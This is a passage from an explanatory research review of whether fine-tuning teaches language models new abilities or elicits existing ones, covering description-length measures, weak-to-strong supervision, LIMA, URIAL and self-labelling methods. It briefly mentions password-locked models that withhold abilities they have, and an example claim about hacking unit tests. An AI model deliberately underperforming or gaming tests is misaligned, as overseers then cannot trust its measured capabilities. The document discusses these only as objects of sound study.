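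Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, adjusted only 200 numbers, but spread the effect of each across the whole network through a fixed random projection. That was enough for the language model RoBERTa to reach 90% of its fully tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Reaching 90% of full performance closes less than 90% of the gap between guessing and full fine-tuning. If guessing scores 50% and full fine-tuning scores 90%, for example, a score of 81% closes about 78% of the gap. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that pretraining reduced the number of adjustable dimensions a model needed, and that larger models tended to need fewer. Both findings fit the elicitation hypothesis, since they suggest that a model learns most of what it needs for the task during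 pretraining.

Still, a task might need few trainable parameters because it is simple, whether or not the model already knew how to do it. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that image classifiers with nearly the same number of weights needed more trainable dimensions on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10. The number required depends on the task as well as the model. The paper's only language experiment used one very small model on one task, and it warns against applying the result to large language models. To show that a low number comes from prior knowledge, researchers would need to repeat the training with a model that lacks that knowledge, as *Bits That Count* did with multiplication.

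### What a small EDL leaves open

EDL depends on the training algorithm. A lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the weights at each step, can make the same model improve more slowly. If the first model in the worked example needed 50 examples instead of 5 for this reason alone, its EDL would be 40 bits instead of 4. Batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates, have a similar effect. With batches of 32, the model predicts the first 32 labels before any update, so its EDL is at least 32 × 0.8, or about 26 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they use data, but comparisons between models are only fair if the algorithm stays the same.

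Small values are also hard to measure. Suppose the final model in the worked example is always 97% sure of its answer. Each label then adds 0.04 bits to the total when the model is right and 5.1 bits when it is wrong. Over 1,000 labels, chance variation in the number of wrong answers shifts the total by about 27 bits either way. With a single run, one could easily distinguish 400 bits from 4, but not 4 from zero. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the variance, particularly with small datasets. Averaging over many short runs would help more than lengthening one, because the noise in the total grows with the number of labels.

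Even a precisely measured small EDL shows only that the model absorbed little information during fine-tuning. The model may already have been using the ability before fine-tuning, the labels may have contained nothing to learn, or the training may have failed. A sharp rise in performance rules out these explanations, but the model might still have learned something new that happened to be simple. Selecting one of 1,024 rules takes 10 bits whether the model already uses those rules or merely finds them easy to learn. Attempts to define superficial alignment by the complexity of a task have the same problem.

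A large EDL does not prove that the ability was missing, either. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to elicit multiple-choice answering from models that certainly had the ability. EDL measures how much the model's predictions improved and how many labels that took, not what happened inside the network. So far, it applies only to supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning.

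### What EDL would mean for weak labels

In the usual definition of EDL, the training and test labels come from the same source. In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train the student on the supervisor's labels and test it on the correct answers. None of these papers works out EDL for that case. The following derivation from the definition uses invented students and is not a published result.

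We can score the student in two ways. The first uses weak labels throughout, including new weak labels for the test set, and measures how much the student absorbed about the supervisor's answers, errors included. The second uses the correct answers throughout, although the student never trains on them:

EDL against weak labels = sum of (loss on the weak label before training on it − final test loss on new weak labels)

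EDL against the truth = sum of (loss on the correct answer before training on the example − final test loss on correct answers)

Only the first is the length of a message that Alice could send to train Bob's copy. The second measures how much the student's predictions of the truth improved over the run.

Suppose three students each train on 1,000 balanced yes-or-no questions, labeled by a supervisor that is right 75% of the time. All three start by guessing. The first already represents the correct concept and settles on it after 20 labels. The second lacks the concept and learns it for a steadily growing share of questions until it has covered them all. The supervisor's errors follow no pattern for these two students, so each ends up assigning 75% probability to the correct answer, matching the accuracy of the labels. The third student trains on labels whose errors do follow a pattern. It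 gradually learns to copy the supervisor, including its mistakes, and ends up assigning 99% probability to the answer the supervisor would give.

| Student | Final accuracy | EDL against weak labels | EDL against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the concept | 100% | 4 bits | 12 bits |
| Learns the concept | 100% | 94 bits | 292 bits |
| Copies the supervisor | 75% | 493 bits | −336 bits |

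The copying student absorbs the most information about the weak labels, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. But its EDL measured against the correct answers is negative, because it now assigns almost all its probability to answers that are wrong a quarter of the time. This raises its average loss on the correct answers from 1 bit to 1.67. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if training doesn't raise the expected test loss, but we can't assume this condition holds when a model is trained on weak labels and tested on correct answers.

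A large EDL against weak labels could mean that the student learned the task or that it learned the supervisor's mistakes, and researchers need the second score to tell which. Mixing the two scores would be misleading. If a researcher summed the student's losses on the weak labels and subtracted its test loss on the correct answers, the first student would appear to have absorbed 400 bits, nearly all of it noise in the supervisor's labels.

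Errors in the weak labels also slow down elicitation. A correct yes-or-no label can provide up to 1 bit, but a label that is wrong at random a quarter of the time can provide no more than 0.19 bits about the correct answer. Picking one concept out of 1,024 would therefore take at least 53 such labels on average, compared with 10 correct ones. With a supervisor that is right only 60% of the time, it would take about 345. A student that improves only after hundreds of weak labels could just be identifying which concept its supervisor is labeling. Counting bits instead of labels avoids overstating how much the student had to learn.

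EDL could also miss some real learning. Donoway and colleagues show in another toy model that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the inputs lowers the average loss by only πΔ. If the supervisor's complementary knowledge covers 5% of the questions and is worth 1 bit on each, it adds at most 50 bits to the EDL of a 1,000-label run. That increase might go unnoticed in the total, so measuring EDL separately on those questions would be more informative.

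Nobody appears to have published a measurement of EDL in a weak-to-strong run. It should be easy to measure, since this requires only the losses from the first pass through the data and a test loss at the end. Weak labels in the form of probabilities slightly complicate this, because Alice can't send "0.8 yes" as a plain yes or no, but the researcher can use the expected code length of a label drawn with that probability. Repeating the run with different dataset sizes, to see whether EDL per example rises or falls, would be more demanding.

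The closest published work varies the number or quality of labels without converting them to bits. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies how best to spend a fixed labelling budget when fine-tuning pretrained models. Depending on the conditions, the best choice was more labels, better labels, or a mixture of cheap and expensive ones. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost, which suggests that fine-tuning on the labels alone had not brought out all of the models' existing knowledge.

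*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is closer to a case of pure teaching. It trains a small strong network, without pretraining, on labels from a weak model that was trained on 5,000 correct examples. With 75 weak labels, the strong network fitted its training data perfectly but did only about as well as the weak model on new examples, while with 2,000 it did better than the weak model. Because this student starts with no knowledge of the task, its EDL against the truth should show the pattern of teaching, so the set-up would make a good control for measurements on pretrained students. With 20,000 weak labels, the strong network generalized well at first but got worse with more training, so its EDL would also depend on when training stopped.

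## The superficial alignment hypothesis as a precedent

Seven months before the first weak-to-strong results, researchers were debating whether fine-tuning a chatbot adds much to what the model learned in pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by repeating it or writing more questions. Developers fix this by fine-tuning the model on example conversations, often then using reinforcement learning to reward the responses people prefer. In this debate, "alignment" means that process.

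In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separate three claims: knowledge comes from pretraining, later training changes style without adding capabilities, and a small number of examples brings out a model's best performance. One of these can be true without the others. Some of the password-locked models, for example, needed hundreds of examples before they used abilities they already had.

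### A thousand good examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts paired with carefully chosen responses. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

They then compared LIMA with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two responses to each prompt and picked the better one or declared a tie. LIMA won or tied 65% of the comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4, using the April 2023 versions of each. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. GPT-4 gave broadly similar verdicts when it replaced the crowd workers as judge.

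Smaller experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model suggested that the quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the responses, but dropping the quality filters lowered their average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

The most suggestive result came from adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training data, which had previously contained none. The share of its conversational replies that the researchers rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem too few to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

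Still, the main comparison tests only the claim about few examples, so a success doesn't prove the other two claims. Nobody compared what the model could do before and after fine-tuning. The judges also chose the response they preferred, which is different from checking whether it was correct.

Measuring the information absorbed might not have settled the matter either. As training went on, LIMA's responses improved while its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, so the researchers had to choose the final version by hand. EDL depends on the final test loss, so it could have missed the improvement.

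### Prompting instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing pretrained (base) models with their aligned versions one token at a time, a token usually being a word or part of one. The aligned model wrote a full response. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen next.

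When Llama-2-7B was compared with its chat version, the token chosen by the chat model was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens on which the models differed most were largely related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "cannot", while the predictions for words that carried the facts were mostly unchanged. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

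Part of that agreement comes from the method. The base model always continued text that the aligned model had written, so it never had to plan the answer itself. Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, although a single token can decide whether an answer is right. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025), a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The aligned model correctly wrote a total of $694, but at the first digit the base model preferred an 8 to the 6.

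Lin and colleagues also tried to get an assistant out of the base model without changing its weights. Their prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, and stays the same for every question. The example answers imitate the style of commercial chatbots, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored responses to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the average scores:

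| Model | Bare template | URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed about 91% of the gap for the smaller model and slightly over 100% for the larger one. Since the weights never changed, the prompted model's abilities must have come from pretraining or from the prompt, and three fixed examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 varied questions.

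The scores are less convincing as a measure of correctness. Llama-2-7B scored 3.56 for factuality with ordinary worked examples in a plain style and 4.16 with URIAL, although URIAL adds no relevant facts. The fuller style of answer may have brought out more of the model's knowledge, or GPT-4 may have scored polished answers too highly. The open models, including those prompted with URIAL, were still weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues say that tuning may be necessary for such tasks.

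### Reasoning and new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. Accuracy *P* rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples *D*:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, every tenfold increase in the number of examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor. That can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it is very different from a plateau after a few hundred examples.

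They also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes in mathematics and multi-hop questions by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Errors in reasoning and calculation kept falling with more examples.

Which fine-tuned model looks better can depend on how the answers are scored. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of the test problems correctly and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the instructions from the LIMA experiment, it preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. On multi-hop questions, however, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

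So for reasoning, a few examples are not enough, and the gains go beyond style. It is less clear that the later examples taught the models to reason, since Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively. That would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that when base models failed a problem on the first attempt, they could often solve it given hundreds of attempts.

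New facts are a cleaner test of the claim about knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining cutoff, including which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They fine-tuned the model on these facts and asked it questions that required one more step, such as who the artist's father was. Accuracy on these two-step questions rose from 12% to 37%. In a copy already trained on multi-hop reasoning, it rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge that a model later uses.

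The paper interprets its results as showing that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. But fine-tuning on the facts improved the two copies by nearly the same amount, 25 and 28 points, so most of the difference between them was there beforehand. The training in reasoning clearly helped when the researchers put the news event in the prompt instead. The copy with that training then gained 44 points, and the other gained 22.

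Learning facts through fine-tuning is slow, and it can damage what the model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with simple factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They first gave the base model 170 attempts at each question, using ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts by how often the model was right, and fine-tuned copies of the model on equal amounts of each kind. All the copies took the same test, on facts that were not in the training data:

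| Facts used for fine-tuning | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Top answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% |

When a dataset mixed known and unknown facts, the model fitted the known ones much faster. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. With further training it memorized the rest, but its accuracy on other questions fell. The copy trained only on unknown facts dropped from 95.6% accuracy at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes, on questions where the base model's top answer had always been correct.

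Gekhman and colleagues, who tested only one model, suggest that it was learning to give answers with no basis in its own knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that earlier studies of this effect mixed different types of knowledge in training, so it is hard to tell which types cause it.

Gekhman and colleagues accept that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but they reject the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style or format. Their evidence is the difference between the first two rows of the table. All the questions had the same format, but the choice of training facts affected how well the model used facts it knew less reliably. On test questions where the base model's top answer had been right only some of the time, the copy trained on similarly uncertain facts scored 69.9%, and the copy trained on firmly known facts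 scored 60.1%.

The training data did not contain the answers to those questions, so this improvement looks like elicitation, even though it is more than a change of style. The elicitation hypothesis is therefore easier to satisfy than the superficial alignment hypothesis, and evidence against the second need not count against the first.

### Making "superficial" measurable

Much of this disagreement is about words. Two later papers replace "superficial" with something researchers can measure.

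Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain from a change to its output layer alone. This last layer turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. They froze the rest of a base Llama-2 model and trained an adjustment to that layer to match the aligned version's predictions. Because the adjustment acts only on the final activations, it can't change how the earlier layers process the text.

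The adjusted models closed the whole gap between base and aligned models in avoiding toxic and unsafe responses. They closed 78% of the gap on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and 58% on grade-school mathematics. On the pastry problem, the adjusted model set out the calculation step by step, as the aligned model did, but added up the costs wrongly and got $894. The base model had added the prices per dozen without multiplying by the quantities. So what Chen and colleagues classify as restyling can make answers more accurate by getting the model to write out its working.

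The remaining 42% in mathematics may not be new ability, because a base model might represent the relevant information in a form that a single linear layer can't read. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* and see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract.

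They propose a definition based on the length of computer programs. The complexity of a task *T* at performance level *δ*, given a model with weights *θ*, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level when it can use the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when it can use a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, new weights, or compressed training examples with code to fine-tune the model on them. The last kind resembles Alice's message to Bob, but it must also include the questions, which Bob already had.

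Nobody can compute the minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs they could find. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. None of the three base models they tested had scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised the score by another six points, to 78.4%. The smallest model, SmolLM3, stopped improving at mathematics only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per weight.

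These figures help reconcile LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues' results. A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's performance on a task, but the last few points take far more. Whether adaptation counts as superficial therefore depends on the level of performance required, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold.

Pretraining clearly matters in these experiments. With a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the best program reached 67.6% in mathematics, compared with 1.1% when the same network had random weights. But the program lengths are only upper limits on the length needed, since shorter programs may exist. The researchers also couldn't estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they couldn't measure how much information the model contributes.

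### How far the analogy goes

The case for elicitation in weak-to-strong training has the same structure as the case for superficial alignment. In both, pretraining supplies the ability and later training only has to select it, which even limited supervision can do.

The shared premise about pretraining has good support. URIAL and the 545-byte program show that models can do much more than their default outputs suggest, and the program was scored on correct answers to mathematics problems. Both results came from tasks that pretrained models could plausibly have learned from human writing, so we can't infer from them how many other tasks a model already represents.

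Selection may not mean the same thing in the two cases. LIMA had to pick up a way of responding, which any single good example shows. In a weak-to-strong run, the format is just yes or no, and the student has to find the right concept even though imitating the supervisor fits the labels better. A token comparison like Lin and colleagues' would find few stylistic tokens here, because the response is a single token that carries the content.

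The numbers of examples aren't comparable either. LIMA's 1,000 training examples came to about 750,000 tokens, while 1,000 yes-or-no labels contain at most 1,000 bits. LIMA needed few examples partly because each one contained so much information. A weak-to-strong run that uses thousands of labels may still give the student far less information than LIMA's 1,000 examples did.

The analogy fails most seriously on label quality. Zhou and colleagues chose their responses for quality, so LIMA never had to be right where its training data were wrong, as a student must be to outperform its weak supervisor. The quality filters also removed answers for their length and style, so the half-point drop without them doesn't necessarily show that poor examples make this kind of training fail. Neither result shows what a model does with labels that are clear, consistent in format and often false.

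Gekhman and colleagues' experiment may help explain how flawed labels can elicit good performance. If a student fits labels that agree with its own knowledge faster than labels that don't, stopping early could leave it with most of the supervisor's correct answers and few of the mistakes. But the unfamiliar facts in their experiment were true and mostly unrelated to one another, so the model had to memorize them one by one. A weak supervisor's mistakes often follow a pattern, which a student could learn much more quickly.

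The scoring also differs, since weak-to-strong experiments count correct answers, while LIMA's judges expressed preferences. In mathematics, the judge usually preferred the LIMA copy of Llama-3-8B despite its wrong answers, but a student like that would have a low PGR.

Chen and colleagues come closest to joining the two lines of research, with an experiment they call weak-to-strong superficial alignment. They used the aligned seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to learn an adjustment to output scores, then applied it to the 13-billion-parameter base model. The larger model's unsafe responses disappeared, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. But the aligned smaller model scored 23.0% and the aligned larger one 32.4%. If we treat these scores as the supervisor and ceiling, the PGR is about −0.66. The larger model took on the smaller one's style and became more useful,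 but it was still worse at mathematics than the smaller model.

The precedent therefore supports the first step in the argument for elicitation, that a pretrained model often has abilities it doesn't show. It gives little support to the step specific to weak supervision, that labels with many errors can bring those abilities out. If such labels can do this, a good prompt with no weak labels might do it too, and researchers can test that on the weak-to-strong tasks.

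## What the student can do from a prompt alone

The quickest way to measure how well a strong model does a task without weak labels is to prompt it. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question, and a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. For a yes-or-no question, researchers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.75. Now suppose the same strong model scores 74% when prompted, without any training on weak labels. It is already 14 points ahead of the supervisor, which would give it a PGR of 0.70. Weak training then adds only one of the six points between the prompted score and the ceiling.

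The fine-tuned student did not get that prompt, so the labels may have served the same purpose as the instruction. But the ability behind the 14 points did not have to come from the labels. The one remaining point could come from learning or from slightly better elicitation.

Two models can also have similar average scores but get different questions right. If the prompted model gets 740 of 1,000 questions right and the trained student gets 750, the student may have gained ten and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 90. In the second case, training on the labels changed many of the student's answers, so the two models are worth comparing question by question.

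In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that weak-to-strong generalization has truly occurred only if the student outperforms the same strong model given no weak supervision. The student in the example barely meets this condition. The students in Goel and colleagues' experiments meet it easily on average, since they started below their supervisors and finished above them. Somerstep and colleagues add that the original OpenAI paper did not make this comparison, which is true of its main results, but the paper also includes a smaller experiment on prompting.

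### Prompting models of different sizes

Burns and colleagues wrote prompts for seven of their language tasks and compared zero-shot prompting, prompting with five correctly labelled examples, and fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. Both kinds of prompting did poorly for most model sizes and improved sharply for the larger ones. For the largest models, five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

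The researchers then replaced the correct labels in the prompt with weak ones. Accuracy fell, but less when the supervisor was stronger. Small students did worse with five weak labels in a prompt than with ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning, while the largest students did about as well or better. Fine-tuning still generally did better than prompting when the researchers added a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels.

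Five yes-or-no labels contain at most five bits. If they help a large student as much as a whole fine-tuning run on weak labels, the student can't have needed much information from the other labels. The five labels were also unreliable. With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, only about 8% of such prompts would be free of errors, and nearly a third would have mostly wrong labels. For the largest models on these seven tasks, this is good evidence for elicitation. For smaller students, prompting worked too poorly to support either elicitation or learning.

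Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leakage, the presence of similar questions in the pretraining data, helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt should work best when it resembles that data. If so, prompting may be a worse guide to future models, whose most important abilities may never have appeared in their training text. They left the conjecture untested, and nobody seems to have published a direct test since. A test would need to compare prompting and fine-tuning both on tasks present in the pretraining data and on tasks known to be absent from it.

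### Inferring the concept from flawed examples

Why should examples with wrong answers help at all? Somerstep and colleagues start from the idea that a language model contains many concepts, or ways of responding, and uses the examples in a prompt to work out which one applies:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(answer | question, concept *k*) · P(concept *k* | examples, question)

In the main illustration, a strong model has to learn to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon-7B, is told to answer as a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it answers in a pirate's voice but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. When GPT-3.5 is given other pirate answers from the weak model as examples, followed by this question, it names Paul Newman in a pirate's voice.

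We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose the strong model starts out 99% sure that the speaker is an ordinary assistant and 1% sure that it is a pirate. If a pirate is 100 times as likely as the assistant to write each pirate-style example, one example raises the probability of the pirate to about 50%, and two raise it to 99%. Both speakers are about equally unlikely to make the mistake about the actor, so it hardly affects these probabilities.

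Somerstep and colleagues turn this into a training method called label refinement:

1. Set aside some of the weakly labelled examples to use in prompts.
2. Put those examples in front of each remaining question and have the untrained strong model write a new answer.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on the new answers instead of the weak ones.

They analyse the method in a simplified setting where each concept is a linear function and the right one is among those the strong model already has. Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels does badly there if the supervisor's errors are systematic. Write B_weak and B_strong for the squared bias of the supervisor and of the untrained strong model, and η for how firmly training holds the student near its starting point. Then the student's expected squared error satisfies

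error ≥ (1/(1 + η))² · B_weak + (η/(1 + η))² · B_strong + a term that is never negative

With η = 0 the student copies the supervisor's bias, and with a very large η it keeps its own. If both squared biases equal 1, no choice of η brings the bound below 0.5, and more weak labels don't help. For refinement, the corresponding result, leaving out constants, is

error ≲ *d*σ²/*n* + Σ (αₖ/α\*) · e^(−*m*ρ), summed over every wrong concept *k*

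Here *d* is the number of input dimensions, σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers, *n* is the number of refined labels and *m* is the number of examples in the prompt. The ratio αₖ/α\* is the weight the model initially gave to a wrong concept divided by the weight it gave to the right one. The first term shrinks with more refined labels and the second with more examples in the prompt. A poor supervisor lowers ρ. If the supervisor's version of the concept overlaps half as much with the correct one, ρ falls to a quarter of its value, and the prompt needs four times as many examples.

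The fine-tuning result has a limited scope. The bound does not apply if the supervisor's errors are random noise. In that case, fine-tuning on enough weak labels finds the right function, though less efficiently than with correct labels. The theory also measures squared error, but in a yes-or-no task a student can be much less confident than it should be and still answer correctly. Somerstep and colleagues note that other theoretical work with different assumptions finds that training directly on weak labels can succeed.

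The result about refinement also assumes that the supervisor's bias never points towards another concept the student has. This fits the pirate task, where getting a fact wrong has nothing to do with the persona. It fits yes-or-no tasks less well, because the rival concept there may be "what this supervisor would answer", and every systematic mistake in the prompt is evidence for it.

In experiments, GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. These are average scores for GPT-4o-mini on questions from TruthfulQA, with Llama-2-7B as the weak supervisor:

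| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak labels passed through an intermediate model | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The second method follows a suggestion by Burns and colleagues. Somerstep and colleagues used the third in place of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss because they couldn't change GPT-4o-mini's training objective. Of the three methods, only refinement kept the facts and picked up the style.

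The researchers also tried mathematics, using three supervisors fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the supervisors' solutions did not improve it on either of two datasets, and often made it substantially worse. Training on refined labels did improve it, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even from those. These students were finished chat models, unlike the pretrained models in the OpenAI experiment, so a plain question probably brought out most of their ability already, which left more performance for weak labels to damage.

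Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove in a more general setting that neither method converges on the right answers, however much data it has. Refinement fails because the strong model may infer the wrong concept from the prompt. If a given kind of prompt leads it to the right concept 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from other concepts, and relabelling more questions doesn't change that share. A longer prompt can reduce the error, as in the earlier theorem, but under general conditions no prompt of fixed length removes it. The researchers also describe a third procedure that does converge, by correcting for these errors mathematically, but they call it idealized and possibly impractical for real tasks.

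This theory explains how elicitation from flawed labels could work. It can't show that this is what happens in a real model, because it assumes that the student has the right concept.

### Labels from the student itself

If a strong model needs only to be shown which concept to use, it might manage without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a set of questions itself. Researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or use them as examples in a prompt. ICM scores a set of labels *D* as follows:

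U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum is called mutual predictability. It is high when the model would confidently give each question *xᵢ* its label *yᵢ* after seeing all the other questions and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The labels false, true, false, true fit one concept, harmlessness, so any three of them make the fourth easy to predict. Four "true" labels would also be easy to predict, so the score needs a penalty for contradictions. The penalty applies when two different answers to the same problem are both labelled correct, or when A is labelled better than B and B better than A.

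Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, favouring those that could contradict a label already assigned. The search can also return to an example it has labelled before.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable when all the other labelled examples are in the prompt.
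4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, accept with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape from a bad start. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and 2% at the thousandth. The fourth step matters because the score's penalty for contradictions is small. At α = 50, a rise of a few hundredths in the total log-probability outweighs one contradictory pair, and Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions.

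They tested ICM on three yes-or-no tasks. GSM8K-verification asks whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem is correct, TruthfulQA whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true, and Alpaca whether one chatbot response is more helpful and harmless than another. The models were pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics and 70 billion for the other two. All columns except the first show accuracy after fine-tuning:

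| Task | Zero-shot | Outside labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels closed about 96% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and training on correct answers. On Alpaca, they beat labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with the correct labels removed from the data file. A co-author also replicated the findings on a different model with separate code.

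The starting labels had little effect. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The pattern of errors in the final labels mattered more. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels worked substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task.

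ICM can only bring out concepts the model already has. It did no better than guessing when it had to label poems by an arbitrary preference for ones that mention the sun. Anthropic's paper also lists long inputs as a limitation, because the search needs many examples in one prompt, but it includes a variant that uses fine-tuning instead.

Wen and colleagues used that variant to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses, on Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels. On average, an assistant trained against it matched one based on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In a direct comparison of the reward models, most scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, but a Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Here human labels seem to have supplied something that self-labelling couldn't.

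### Simpler ways to self-label

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM were needed. They first tried few-shot prompts with random labels. These labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the prompts still closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples.

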